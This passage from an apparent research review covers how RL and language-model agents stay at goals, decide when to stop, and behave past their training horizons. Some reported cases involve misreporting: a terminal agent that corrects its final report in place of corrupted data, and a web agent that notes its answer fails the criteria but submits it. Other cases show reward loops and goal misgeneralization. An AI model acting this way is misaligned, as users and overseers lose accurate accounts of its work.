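The most direct remedy is to continue the episode after arrival and reward every step inside the region. For the point mass and a 16-second run, the best plan is then to enter at a speed of 1.41 and stop just before the far edge, which gives 11.6 seconds in the region. But the run has to continue well past arrival, so much of the simulation time goes to an agent that is standing still. A time limit close to arrival would bring back the problem. If the run ended after 4.1 seconds and the algorithm counted nothing beyond that, full acceleration all the way would be the best plan under the occupancy reward too, because the mass would still be inside the region when time ran out.

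Rewarding an agent for occupancy, the time it spends at the goal, doesn't ensure that it learns to spend much time there. Contrastive learning is an occupancy method, but the survival method had substantially higher occupancy on 7 of 12 tasks, with networks half as deep. In one of the ant mazes, it did so even with k = 1, an objective that ignores occupancy. A policy that reliably reaches the goal and can correct an overshoot may therefore spend more time there than one that was trained to stay but is worse at getting there.

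The minimum-time formulation of Vasan and colleagues ends an episode only when the arm is almost at rest in the target. For the point mass, this condition changes the best plan from full acceleration to braking from halfway, and lengthens the trip from 4 to 5.7 seconds. It also makes the goal harder to find by chance, because the agent has to be in the right place at the right speed. A softer version is to penalize speed. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) do this in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* for a simulated underwater vehicle that has to reach a point at the surface. The penalty per step for a speed of 1 is the same as for being 0.45 units away from the target. This slows the vehicle along the whole route, unlike a condition on arrival.

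Neither version covers what happens next. If the mass comes to rest at the centre and the network then outputs full thrust, the mass leaves the region one second later. A policy that has learned to brake on the way in will often keep correcting the mass's motion inside the region, but this isn't certain if episodes end at the moment of rest.

### Smoothing the actions

Dithering matters most on real machines. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) warns that rapid oscillation of the actions wears out components, shortens their life and can be dangerous. Most remedies add a penalty for it during training. The best-known is CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which Mysore and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. The policy maximises

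J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S

where J is the usual objective. L_T is the difference between the actions that the policy takes in two consecutive states. L_S is the difference between its actions in a state and in a randomly chosen similar state, so it penalises a policy that overreacts to noise in its observations. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of the two penalties.

Mysore and colleagues tested the idea on a one-dimensional goal-tracking task with no noise or complicated dynamics. Ordinary agents learned to switch back and forth, almost always outputting one of two extremes, to reach the goal as fast as possible. CAPS brought them much closer to the ideal response. Across all their tasks, the smoothed policies did about as well as the others or better. *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (2023) notes that the method also considerably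 reduced power consumption on a real quadrotor drone.

If the critic's errors near a goal are larger than the differences in value between actions, a penalty on changes in action (L_T) favours roughly repeating the previous action, so the agent shuffles less. The penalty does little against wandering, and may even encourage it. A mass that flies through the goal at constant full thrust never changes its action, so L_T is zero. A mass that stops at the goal has to switch from full thrust in one direction to full thrust in the other, and is penalised for that switch.

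Later methods try to limit this side effect. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) drops L_S, because L_T had mattered more in the CAPS experiments, and penalises changes in the rate at which the action changes. The action can then vary a good deal, as long as it varies steadily. But according to *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this requires two consecutive steps for each update, and therefore more computation and a modified replay buffer. The same paper points out that methods with two separate penalties offer no clear way to balance them.

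Designers can instead subtract a penalty for changing the action from the reward. This is common, but the 2026 paper cites earlier reports that it can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse. The paper on the action Jacobian penalty notes that designers usually keep such penalties small so that they don't interfere with the main reward, which also makes their effect small. It proposes directly penalising how strongly the policy's action responds to small changes in the state.

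Even a penalty of this last kind can fail. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) compared several methods, one of which smooths the policy only within an extremely small neighbourhood of each state. On a double-pendulum task, observation noise made a policy trained with that method jitter.

### Guarantees of reaching and staying

All these methods make a policy more likely to stay at the goal, but they don't guarantee it. Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024) write in *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* that, in practice, an agent that relies only on a learned critic and a learned policy can't be guaranteed to reach its goal. They therefore add a fallback policy, such as a standard industrial controller, that already reaches the goal, though not in the best way.

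At each step, the algorithm tries to update the critic so that the value of the current state exceeds the value of the last accepted state by a fixed margin. If it succeeds, the learned policy acts. Otherwise the fallback acts, except that the learned policy is sometimes chosen at random, with a probability that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The critic's values have an upper limit, so the update can succeed only a finite number of times, and the random exceptions also eventually stop. From then on the fallback is in control, and the agent is at least as likely to reach the goal as it would be using the fallback alone.

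This guarantee does not ensure that the agent stays at the goal. Osinenko and colleagues describe the task as reaching the goal region and not leaving it, but their formal definition only requires the agent's distance from the region to come arbitrarily close to zero again and again. The swinging point mass meets this definition because it passes through the goal every 8 seconds forever. A fallback that settles at the goal would make the combined agent settle too, but this depends on which fallback is chosen.

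Bolychev and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, use a stricter definition, in which the distance has to go to zero and stay there. They also phase out the fallback during training, so that it chooses most of the actions at first and the network acts alone by the end. They prove that, while the two share control, the combination inherits the fallback's probability of reaching the goal and staying. The proof assumes an episode of unlimited length, and they stress that it explains their results and is not a guarantee for episodes of ordinary length.

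For the network alone, they prove a bound. Suppose the combination settles within a distance d of the goal with probability at least 1 − ε before the episode ends. Run the combination and the network from the same starting state, record the largest distance between their states at any step, and let Δ be the average of this number over many pairs of runs. Then for any extra distance δ, the network settles within d + δ of the goal with a probability of at least

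1 − ε − Δ/δ

With ε = 0.01 and Δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.89 for δ = 0.5, but only 0.49 for δ = 0.1. The underwater vehicle's goal region is 0.8 units wide, so a useful guarantee would require the network to follow the combination very closely. The bound also weakens in longer episodes, because the largest distance can only grow as the episode continues.

In the experiments, the network steered an underwater vehicle to its goal in 99 percent of episodes, compared with 76 percent for ordinary TD3. These figures cover the period between 2.7 and 3 million training steps, when the fallback was no longer in use. The fallback alone always got the vehicle to the goal but took it deep into a contaminated zone, which the trained network almost completely avoided. In another task, a robot had to collect a moving treasure on its way to a goal. The network reached the goal in 94 percent of episodes and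 ordinary TD3 in 32 percent.

These percentages count arrivals and do not measure whether the agent stayed. The treasure task could not have tested that, because the episode ends at the goal and the robot always moves at the same speed. At best, the robot could circle inside the goal region, which has a radius of 0.05, because its tightest turn has a radius of 0.048. The method also requires an already working controller. Bolychev and colleagues chose tasks where one was easy to write and left out humanoid robots, for which they consider building a fallback controller a difficult problem in itself.

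## How do agents behave when they must decide for themselves to stop?

In the robot tasks so far, the simulator usually ended the episode when it detected that the robot had arrived, so the policy didn't have to judge this. Many agents have to judge for themselves when they are done. A navigating robot can have an action that means "I am done", and a language model working on a task can output a final answer instead of another command. Ending the run is one more action for the policy to learn, and the agent can take it too early, too late or never.

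### The stop action in navigation

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives a working group's advice on testing agents that navigate buildings. Some earlier tests ended the episode as a success as soon as the agent came close enough to the goal, so an agent that got there by chance passed. The group recommended adding an action, DONE, and measuring the agent's distance from the goal when it outputs DONE, even if it was closer earlier. An agent that never outputs DONE fails. By default, "close enough" means within twice the agent's body width, which is 0.4 metres for an agent 0.2 metres wide.

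The group also proposed a score that accounts for the length of the route. A successful episode scores the shortest possible distance divided by the distance the agent travelled, and a failed one scores 0. If the goal is 10 metres away and the agent overshoots it by 5 metres, turns round and stops at the goal, it has travelled 20 metres and scores 0.5. If it doesn't turn round, it scores 0.

Choosing when to stop is a bet. Suppose a robot stands at a door that it thinks is the right one with probability q, and the only other candidate is 20 steps away. Stopping at the right door earns 1. Stopping now is therefore worth q. If the robot first walks to the other door, it finds out which one is right, and then stops there or walks back, which is worth

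γ^20 (1 − q) + γ^40 q

Suppose a robot is at one of two doors, and q is the probability that it is at the right one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, stopping immediately is better if q is above 0.71. With γ = 0.9, it is better if q is above 0.11, so the best policy often stops at a door that is probably wrong. A time limit can have the same effect, because with fewer than 20 steps left the robot can't reach the other door and should stop at once, however unsure it is.

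### Passing the goal without stopping there

In vision-and-language navigation, the agent must follow written directions through a building it may never have seen, such as going up the stairs, past a piano and along a hallway. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known test, Room-to-Room. The agent moves between photographed viewpoints about 2.25 metres apart in real buildings and succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. To separate finding the goal from recognising it, the paper also reports "oracle success", which counts every route that came within 3 metres of the goal at any point.

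The last column below divides the first number by the second. It gives the share of routes passing the goal that also ended there.

| | Success (%) | Oracle success (%) | Ended at the goal, of those that passed it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, buildings from training | 38.6 | 52.9 | 73 |
| Neural network, new buildings | 20.4 | 26.6 | 77 |
| Random walker, new buildings | 13.2 | 18.3 | 72 |
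| People, new buildings | 86.4 | 90.2 | 96 |

The random walker picks a direction and moves forward five times, so it never decides where to stop. It still ended at the goal on 72 percent of the routes that passed the goal, almost as often as the network. In the training buildings, its share was 74 percent, slightly above the network's. This share is a rough measure of how well an agent chooses where to stop, since a short route that passes the goal has few other places to end. Even so, the network had learned to find the goal more often than chance without becoming much better at recognising it.

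The way the network learned to stop may be part of the reason. At each step of training, it had to predict the next action on the shortest path to the goal, and stopping was correct only at the goal. In one version, the agent always stayed on the shortest path, so it never saw what lay beyond the goal. In the other, it followed its own predictions and could overshoot, and then the correct action was to turn back. On one set of new buildings, 67 percent of the first version's routes that reached the goal at some point also ended there, compared with 77 percent for the second. In the training buildings, the two versions were about equal.

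Later researchers worked on the gap directly. *Mind the Gap* (2023), for instance, tries to raise the success rate by going back to the routes that pass the goal. Success rates have since risen to above 85 percent for the best methods in simulated buildings that the agents had not seen, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). That is close to the 86.4 percent that people reached in 2017, and it means that all failures, including missed stops, make up less than 15 percent of episodes. One representative method fell from 61 percent in simulation to 22 percent on a physical robot in ten real scenes, though this figure doesn't separate missed stops from other errors. A system that planned waypoints first and left the steering to a separate controller reached 51 percent.

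Tests still need a way to end episodes when an agent never stops. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) tests agents that move through a simulated home to answer questions. An episode ends when the agent outputs Done, has used three times the steps of a reference route, or has made no progress in position for eight steps in a row. The last rule catches an agent that is stuck, but it could also catch one that is turning in place to look around, since eight turns of 15 degrees, the smallest available, cover only a third of a circle.

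### When a language model stops

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It ends an answer with a special end marker, which it has learned to predict like any other token. A language-model agent works in turns. The model outputs a command or a click, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model takes another turn. The run ends when the model marks the task complete or reaches a limit on turns or tokens.

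Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, tested how the length of training examples affects an agent's decision to stop. Their agents solve tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. The researchers trained four versions of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, to imitate about 59,400 completed runs by a stronger model. The versions are called 4K, 8K, 12K and 16K after the number of tokens used from the start of each run, from 4,096 to 16,384. These limits applied only to the training examples, not to how long the agent could run when tested. The sizes of the subsets that Dang and colleagues later drew imply that roughly two thirds of the recorded runs were longer than 8,192 tokens, so the training data for the 4K and 8K versions left out the endings of most runs.

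Each version attempted every task in Terminal-Bench, a standard test for such agents, eight times.

| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successes after recovering from an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Training time (hours) | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |

The 4K version tended to give up too soon, which Dang and colleagues call under-persistence. In one task, the agent has to write a program that collects data from a web page, but the data come out corrupted. When the 4K version saw the fault, it never recovered. It declared the output acceptable, corrected the final report instead of the data, or spent its remaining turns on an unrelated error. The 16K version solved this task five times. In four of those runs it saw the fault and fixed it, once after 22 turns. In another task, the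 agent can repair a build of old Fortran code only after the build fails. The 4K version succeeded in two of eight runs and the 16K version in seven of eight. The 16K version took fewer turns per run on this task than the 8K version, 12.9 against 15.5, so it was not simply trying for longer.

Dang and colleagues also report the opposite fault in the 16K version, over-persistence, in which the agent keeps acting when it should stop. Their example is a task in the text editor Vim. The 8K version solved it in 5 of 8 attempts, averaging 13.0 turns per run, and the 16K version in 3 of 8, averaging 23.1. This is weak evidence, because two agents that each had a 50 percent chance of success would differ by two or more successes in eight attempts about 45 percent of the time, and they themselves treat differences of one or two as noise. The 4K version, which is supposed to stop too early, took the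 most turns, averaging 28.3, and solved the task four times.

The average over all tasks is also hard to interpret. Successful runs averaged 10.8 turns with 12K and 12.7 with 16K, but the 16K version also solved some long tasks more often, which alone raises the average. A task that requires repairing the version of a software package gives a better comparison, because all the agents trained on 16K tokens solved it in every attempt. The ordinary 16K version took 17.5 turns, while one trained first on 8K and then on a selected half of the longer examples took 9.9, so the ordinary version used more turns without solving the task more often. Selection did not fix every problem, though, as the same agent never succeeded on the Vim task.

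The failed runs suggest how the extra turns do harm. On the web page task, the 16K agent often had a working program, noticed a small formatting problem, and then either kept correcting it or introduced a new error that broke the program. In other failed runs, the same agent checked its work only superficially and stopped while the result was still wrong. These observations come from reading individual runs, and Dang and colleagues do not report how often each happened. The runs do suggest that the same agent can be too persistent in some attempts at a task and not persistent enough in others.

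### Stopping early after short training

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case of early stopping in agents that use websites. The agent can click, type, scroll, go back, search, or stop with an answer. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B, another open model, with limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps per run, then tested it with a limit of 30. The agent trained with 5 steps improved quickly, then got worse with further training, and often stopped too early in the test with plenty of steps left.

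This is unsurprising given the training method, which kept only successful runs and trained the model to repeat the actions in them. With a limit of 5, every successful run ended within 5 steps, so the training data contained no long searches that succeeded. Most tasks needed about 6 steps on average. Shen and colleagues add that a short limit produces fewer and shorter successful runs, which leaves less to learn from.

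Starting with a long limit caused a different problem. The agent trained with a 20-step limit learned slowly, and at first it treated going back or clicking random links as useful, because some runs with those actions happened to succeed. In larger experiments on the WebVoyager test, the untrained model solved 55.8 percent of the tasks, the model trained with a 10-step limit solved 59.1 percent, and the model trained with a 30-step limit solved only 45.2 percent. The 10-step agent used fewer and fewer steps as training went on, while the 30-step agent began to explore aimlessly. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 during training gave the best result, 64.8 percent, and runs under this schedule first got shorter and then longer.

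Shen and colleagues also tried sending the agent a fixed message asking it to think again each time it declared a task complete. It changed its action in about a quarter of cases. In one run, it had stopped because the right address was already on the page, and then it realised that the task was to change the address. With repeated checks, the success rate on 62 tasks rose from 23 percent to at least 28 percent, or about three more tasks, but too many checks made the agent replace correct answers with wrong ones. An agent can also notice an error without correcting it. One trained agent had to find a software project from 2022, found one from 2021, wrote that it did not meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway.

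### Scoring runs that never finish

The reward for an unfinished run affects what the agent learns about stopping. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate simulated everyday apps by writing code, with a limit of 50 turns. A run scores 1 if it passes every test at the end and 0 otherwise. Runs that loop until the limit score 0, the same as a wrong answer, and so do runs that time out because the agent wrote a program that never finishes. They leave out runs that crash because of the server, because a 0 would penalise the agent for an ending it did not cause.

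How strongly a 0 discourages looping depends on the other runs. The method starts 32 runs of the same task, subtracts the average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If k of the 32 runs succeed, each failed run gets

−√(k / (32 − k))

If half the runs in a group succeed, a run that looped gets −1. If all the others succeed, it gets −5.6. If none succeed, it gets 0, so looping to the limit is not penalized on a task the agent never solves. For a task with a 5 percent chance of success, a group of 32 contains at least one success 81 percent of the time, but a group of 8 does so only 34 percent of the time. Looping on hard tasks therefore goes mostly unpenalized in small groups. With 8 runs per task, the trained agent's score fell by 16.4 percentage points, though Pu and colleagues point out that this version also had only a quarter of the data.

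In a second experiment, in which the agent repairs faults in real software, they gave a score of −0.2 to runs that crash, time out or produce no usable patch (a set of changes to the code). A wrong patch still scores 0. They describe this as separating runs that gave them nothing to test from runs that gave a wrong result. The penalty also changes the incentive to stop. Suppose that 4 runs in a group of 16 time out and the other 12 submit wrong patches. After the same standardisation, a time-out gets −1.73 and a wrong patch gets +0.58, so training makes submitting a wrong patch more likely. A penalty of −1 would give the same numbers, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty in such a group. On tasks it cannot solve, the agent learns to submit something before time runs out, like the robot at the uncertain door with too few steps left to check the other one.

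### Runs that nobody ends

An agent without a task has no answer to submit and no goal to recognise. Stefan Szeider's 2025 paper *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* put language models in this position. His software called a model repeatedly, fed the model's output back to it and gave it a memory that lasted between calls. He made 18 runs with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. Each agent carried out projects that took several cycles, studied its own thinking as a research subject, or developed theories about its own nature. Some models did the same thing in every run.

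With only three runs per model, that consistency is easy to overrate. If every model chose among the three patterns at random, each would have a one in nine chance of showing the same pattern in all three runs, and the chance that at least one of the six did so would be about 51 percent. Consistency in several models at once is less likely to be luck, but 18 runs give only a rough estimate of how often each model follows each pattern.

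Anthropic reported a much larger sample in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document it published with the model in May 2025. Its researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them an open-ended prompt, such as that they were free to do as they liked. In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity and mutual gratitude, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or near-empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained for it on purpose. It also counted the words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each, so the drift is a measured tendency of this model in this set-up, although the company was studying its own product.

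The set-up probably contributes to the drift. Each copy of the model receives text from a partner with the same habits, so a small leaning towards warmth or mysticism can grow with every exchange, and nobody brings in another subject. But the drift also appeared in automated safety tests, where the model had a task or role. About 13 percent of those conversations reached the same state within 50 turns.

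Anthropic also ran conversations that the models could end at any time. The models ended them after about seven turns, at what they described as natural points of completion. They still talked about consciousness and thanked each other, but they mostly did not go on to the emoji and spiritual themes.

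## What happens when a policy runs longer than its training episodes?

Most policies have no stop action, so how long they run depends on whoever started them. A policy trained in episodes of 200 steps may end up running for a million. Its behavior can change along the way for four reasons:

- The run reaches states that no training episode contained.
- Small errors add up until they matter.
- The policy observes a clock, and the clock leaves the range it had in training.
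- The policy learned to pursue something that was useful only under the conditions early in an episode, and those conditions have ended.

Sometimes none of these applies, and the policy simply carries on.

### Two hours of hopping

In 2018, Pardo and colleagues trained a policy for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of 200 steps. They used PPO with time-limit bootstrapping, so the critic did not learn that rewards stop at a time-out. The robot then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time and 5,000 times the length of a training episode.

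A hopping policy can easily run past the length of its training episodes because the motion repeats. After each hop, the robot returns to nearly the same posture and speed, and the policy does not observe how far it has travelled, so its observations late in a long run are similar to those from training. A task without such a cycle could lead the policy into states it did not encounter in training.

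Bootstrapping also clearly beat standard PPO in the 300-step comparison on Hopper and Walker2D, which included a version of standard PPO trained with a 1,000-step limit. The test runs could last up to a million steps, but the score was the discounted sum of rewards with γ = 0.99. Under that score, a robot that earns a steady reward and falls at step 300 gets 95 percent of the score of one that never falls. The comparison therefore mostly measures the first few hundred steps, and the evidence for long-run behavior comes from the million-step run. Pardo and colleagues do not report how many of their ten seeds produced a policy that lasted that long. Tests of walking policies this long seem to be rare, so it is hard to know how typical the result is.

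The number of targets reached in the cube-pushing task is a better score for this purpose because it counts late successes as much as early ones. After training on 50-step episodes, the policy with bootstrapping reached far more targets in 1,000-step test runs than standard PPO did. But the target jumps to a new place each time the cube touches it, so the long run is a series of short trips like those in training, except that each trip starts wherever the last one left the ball and the cube.

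### Errors that add up

Hopper could not have lasted two hours if its errors had accumulated. Suppose that a policy strays slightly from its intended path. At each step, the closed loop multiplies the existing deviation e by a factor a, and imperfect actions add another 0.001:

e(t+1) = a e(t) + 0.001

| Factor a | Deviation after 50 steps | Deviation after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the policy corrects deviations) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
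| 1 (nothing corrects them) | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| 1.02 (deviations feed themselves) | 0.085 | about 1,000 |

All three factors look harmless in training episodes of 50 steps. One robot can have more than one of them. For example, a walking robot may correct every disturbance to its balance while its heading slowly drifts, because its reward doesn't depend on the direction it faces.

In other tasks, a single mistake ruins the run. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, it completes 82 percent of 20-step runs but only 37 percent of 100-step runs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found roughly this geometric decline in language-model agents, using 10,664 recorded runs of different lengths. Success rates fell steadily as runs got longer, except on tasks that were trivial for the model. The speed of the decline depended almost as much on the type of task as on the model.

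If an agent's success rate declines exactly geometrically with episode length, a precise measurement at one length predicts the rate at every other length. In that case, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* goes too far in concluding that a pass at a benchmark's usual length is almost no guide to what happens twenty steps later. But the success rate is difficult to measure precisely. An agent with a true success rate of 86 percent passes 20 test runs out of 20 about 5 percent of the time. A perfect result in 20 runs is therefore compatible with a success rate of only 47 percent at five times the length.

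*Tape* (2026) tests agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Seven types of agent were trained with a limit of 32 steps and then tested with a limit of 64. Their success rates fell by a relative 4 to 6 percent on rules from training and 14 to 15 percent on new rules. However, no agent succeeded in more than 8.2 percent of runs at either length, so the result mostly describes agents that had not learned the task. The paper also reports the final distance from the target, but this always equals one minus the success rate, so it is not independent evidence.

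### A clock outside its range

A time-aware policy has a more abrupt problem. Pardo and colleagues gave their agents the remaining time as a number scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If that number starts at 1 and reaches −1 at a limit of 1,000 steps, it is −3 at step 2,000 and −19 at step 10,000. Those values are new to the network even when the robot's body is in a familiar state. In Hopper, the closest training inputs came just before the limit, when the robot threw itself forward, so the policy may well keep trying to leap.

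Holding the clock at a value from the middle of a training episode, as in a receding horizon, avoids this problem. Any failures that remain have another cause.

Other inputs that grow with time, such as the drifting front angle of the Swimmer robot, can unintentionally indicate how much time has passed, and they too can go beyond the range seen in training.

Pardo and colleagues point out that if a task always starts in the same state and has no randomness, a policy that knows the time can act optimally by following a fixed list of actions, one for each time step, and ignoring everything else. Such a list may be easier to learn than a policy that reacts to the state, but it has no actions for steps past the training horizon and cannot correct an error.

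### Shields without monsters

In the examples so far, the policy loses some of its skill in the longer run, but it can also keep its skill and use it for the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a 14-by-14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple gives a reward of 1. A collision with a monster gives a reward of −1, unless the agent carries a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy collects shields while monsters remain, then collects apples.

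Shah and colleagues trained agents in episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them for 200 steps. The agents trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" lead to much the same behavior. Later in the test, the agents had often destroyed all the monsters, and the two rules then lead to different behavior.

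Even an agent that cared only about the next 25 steps would have no reason to collect shields once the monsters are gone, because an apple is then worth 1 and a shield nothing, however many steps remain. The training rewards never favored collecting useless shields, but they gave the agent little incentive to tell them from useful ones.

The agents were partly right. They collected more apples than an agent that always prefers shields would, so their behavior lay between the two rules. The result is fairly robust. Shah and colleagues trained ten seeds per episode length for at least 3 billion steps each, dropped the best and the worst, and averaged 100 test runs for each of the remaining eight.

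Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the rate of an agent that moves at random. Training on 100 steps was enough for a 200-step test because the training episodes included time without monsters. Short episodes that sometimes started without monsters would probably have worked too, since the problem was a lack of training without monsters rather than the number of steps.

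Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps the abilities it would need for the intended task, but its behavior fits a different goal. The definition concerns only behavior, so the network need not represent a goal internally. They contrast goal misgeneralization with the failure of an agent in another environment, which gets stuck near the top of the map when they flip its view upside down. That failure is easy to notice, whereas an agent that dodges monsters and picks up shields looks competent.

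An agent's own actions can also eliminate the conditions it learned in. In another of their environments, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops, and the grid holds up to ten trees. New trees appear more often when more trees are standing. By their formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none.

This agent learned continuously, without episodes. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the chance of regrowth from an empty grid was exactly zero, it never recovered. In a short test that began with ten trees, the fastest cutter could easily have scored highest.

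### Atari games without a time cap

Atari games are a common test for reinforcement learning, and researchers usually cap each game at 5 or 30 minutes. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) removed the cap in both training and testing. A game could last up to 100 hours, but it ended early if the agent went five minutes without reward. Because the agents also trained without the cap, the experiment does not test them beyond their training conditions, but it does show how they play past the usual limit.

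They tested Rainbow, then a leading algorithm, and their own extension of it, Rainbow-IQN. On their scale, 0 percent is the score of a random player and 100 percent is the human world record. These are the results over 58 games, in percent:

| | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, median | 2.35 | 2.61 | 2.83 |
| Rainbow, mean | 14.86 | 17.09 | 24.54 |
| Rainbow-IQN, median | 2.61 | 2.81 | 3.13 |
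| Rainbow-IQN, mean | 17.62 | 20.18 | 30.89 |

The median hardly changed, so extra time did not help much in a typical game. The mean rose because of a few games that never end. Both agents were still playing and scoring in Atlantis and Defender after 100 hours, as was Rainbow-IQN in Asteroids. Toromanoff and colleagues count an endless game as 200 percent. If Rainbow-IQN had scored close to zero in these three games under the 30-minute cap, they would account for 10.3 of the 10.7 points its mean gained.

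A time limit can therefore hide a large difference between two policies. In Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN learned to play indefinitely in all five training runs, while Rainbow did so in none. In Atlantis, several earlier algorithms had almost identical published scores because they all survived until the time limit, so their scores depended mainly on the time allowed.

Extra time did not help agents that had settled into a poor routine. In Bank Heist, the agent learned that a bonus reappears when it changes level, and it kept collecting the same bonus until the game's own time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. In Tennis, where an untrained player loses far more points than it wins, agents learn not to serve. The five-minute rule ends a run like that, but it does not end the Bank Heist loop, which keeps producing rewards.

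Long runs also exposed faults in the simulator. BattleZone regularly froze, and more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. In Asterix, the score counter returns to zero at one million, which the software reports as a reward of minus one million. An agent that played almost perfectly therefore appeared to drop to the score of random play.

Agents have improved a great deal since 2019. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists median scores of about 50 percent of the world record for the best algorithms, compared with 3 percent for Rainbow-IQN. These figures probably come from capped games. The highest Atlantis score in the list is about 3.8 million, but Rainbow could already play Atlantis indefinitely, so a later agent that played well should have scored higher without a cap.

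### Why longer training is not always the answer

Longer training episodes solved the problem in the monster game, but they take more compute. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes this difficulty for language models that learn to solve problems by writing out their reasoning. The model gets a positive reward only if it finishes within a token limit, so it tends to stop near that limit even when a test allows more. If it continues, it has to extend texts longer than any it saw in training. Raising the limit makes training less effective and much more compute-intensive, and a new problem may still need more tokens than the limit allows. Shen and colleagues found a similar trade-off with the step limits of their web agents.

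Even when longer training is practical, it may not change the policy. *Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026) simulates a bricklayer's career in 49 yearly steps. Hard work pays more right away but causes damage that the policy cannot observe until it is severe. M, which measures how well the body has held up, starts at 1 and falls faster and faster once it drops below 0.6. Maass and Janzen fixed how the worker divides time among seven activities and trained the policy only to choose the level of effort.

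Training runs covered 13, 20, 30 or 49 years, with ten seeds for each, and every test covered all 49 years. At each training length, six to eight of the ten seeds learned to start at full effort and reduce it steadily. In these seeds, M ended at 0.523 regardless of training length. Under the reference policy, which Maass and Janzen calculated by backward induction, effort was low from the start and M ended at 0.794.

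When run for 49 years, the policies trained on 13 years did what policies trained on 49 years did. Both were wrong in the same way, so a test that compared them would not have found the problem.

Their explanation is that the policy commits to high effort before it can learn about the distant future. The eight seeds that settled on this behavior in 49-year training all reached full effort at the starting state within the first 1 percent of training. A simplified model with two effort levels shows why. If reward is proportional to effort, the expected first update favors high effort whenever

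H < 1 + 1 / (2κē)

where H is the training horizon, κ is the damage per unit of effort, and ē is the average of the two effort levels. With effort levels of 0.2 and 1 and κ = 0.02, this covers every horizon up to 42 steps. Beyond that, the model no longer guarantees the result, but high effort may still win.

Maass and Janzen tested the explanation by starting the network at low effort. Four seeds in ten then avoided the usual pattern, compared with two before, so the starting point explains only part of it. One of the four ended with M at 0.846, above the reference of 0.794, because the backward induction had not considered effort levels below 0.2. The reference is therefore a good benchmark but not an upper limit. The pattern was weaker in a second simulation, of a 20-season basketball career. Only four seeds in ten followed it in full-length training, and M ended at 0.614 to 0.648 across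 four training lengths, against a reference of 0.764. Both simulations use the same engine, so the second is not a fully independent check.

Maass and Janzen also tried letting training runs continue past an ending. When the policy could choose its activities too, the career ended if the main activity took up less than 15 percent of the worker's time over five years. With ordinary PPO, the worker lost the job at an average age of 27.8. When training runs continued past the job loss, with a penalty in place of the ending, the average fell to 24.7. They attribute this to the form of the penalty, saying that the penalty at each step outweighed the extra reward from the main activity and so drew the policy towards spending no time on that activity.

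Longer training can also damage abilities that shorter training would have produced. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) studies policies that learn to reach goals from recorded runs. Each training example pairs a state and an action with a goal, which is a state that the same run reached later. The "horizon" is how much later the run reached that goal, not the length of the episode.

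In a test of what the policies had learned, a planner that knew the best route set subgoals a fixed distance ahead of each policy, so they all faced the same short trips. Policies trained to imitate the recorded actions did much worse on these trips when their training goals had been more distant. Policies trained by reinforcement learning also did worse, but the drop was smaller and its size depended on the algorithm.

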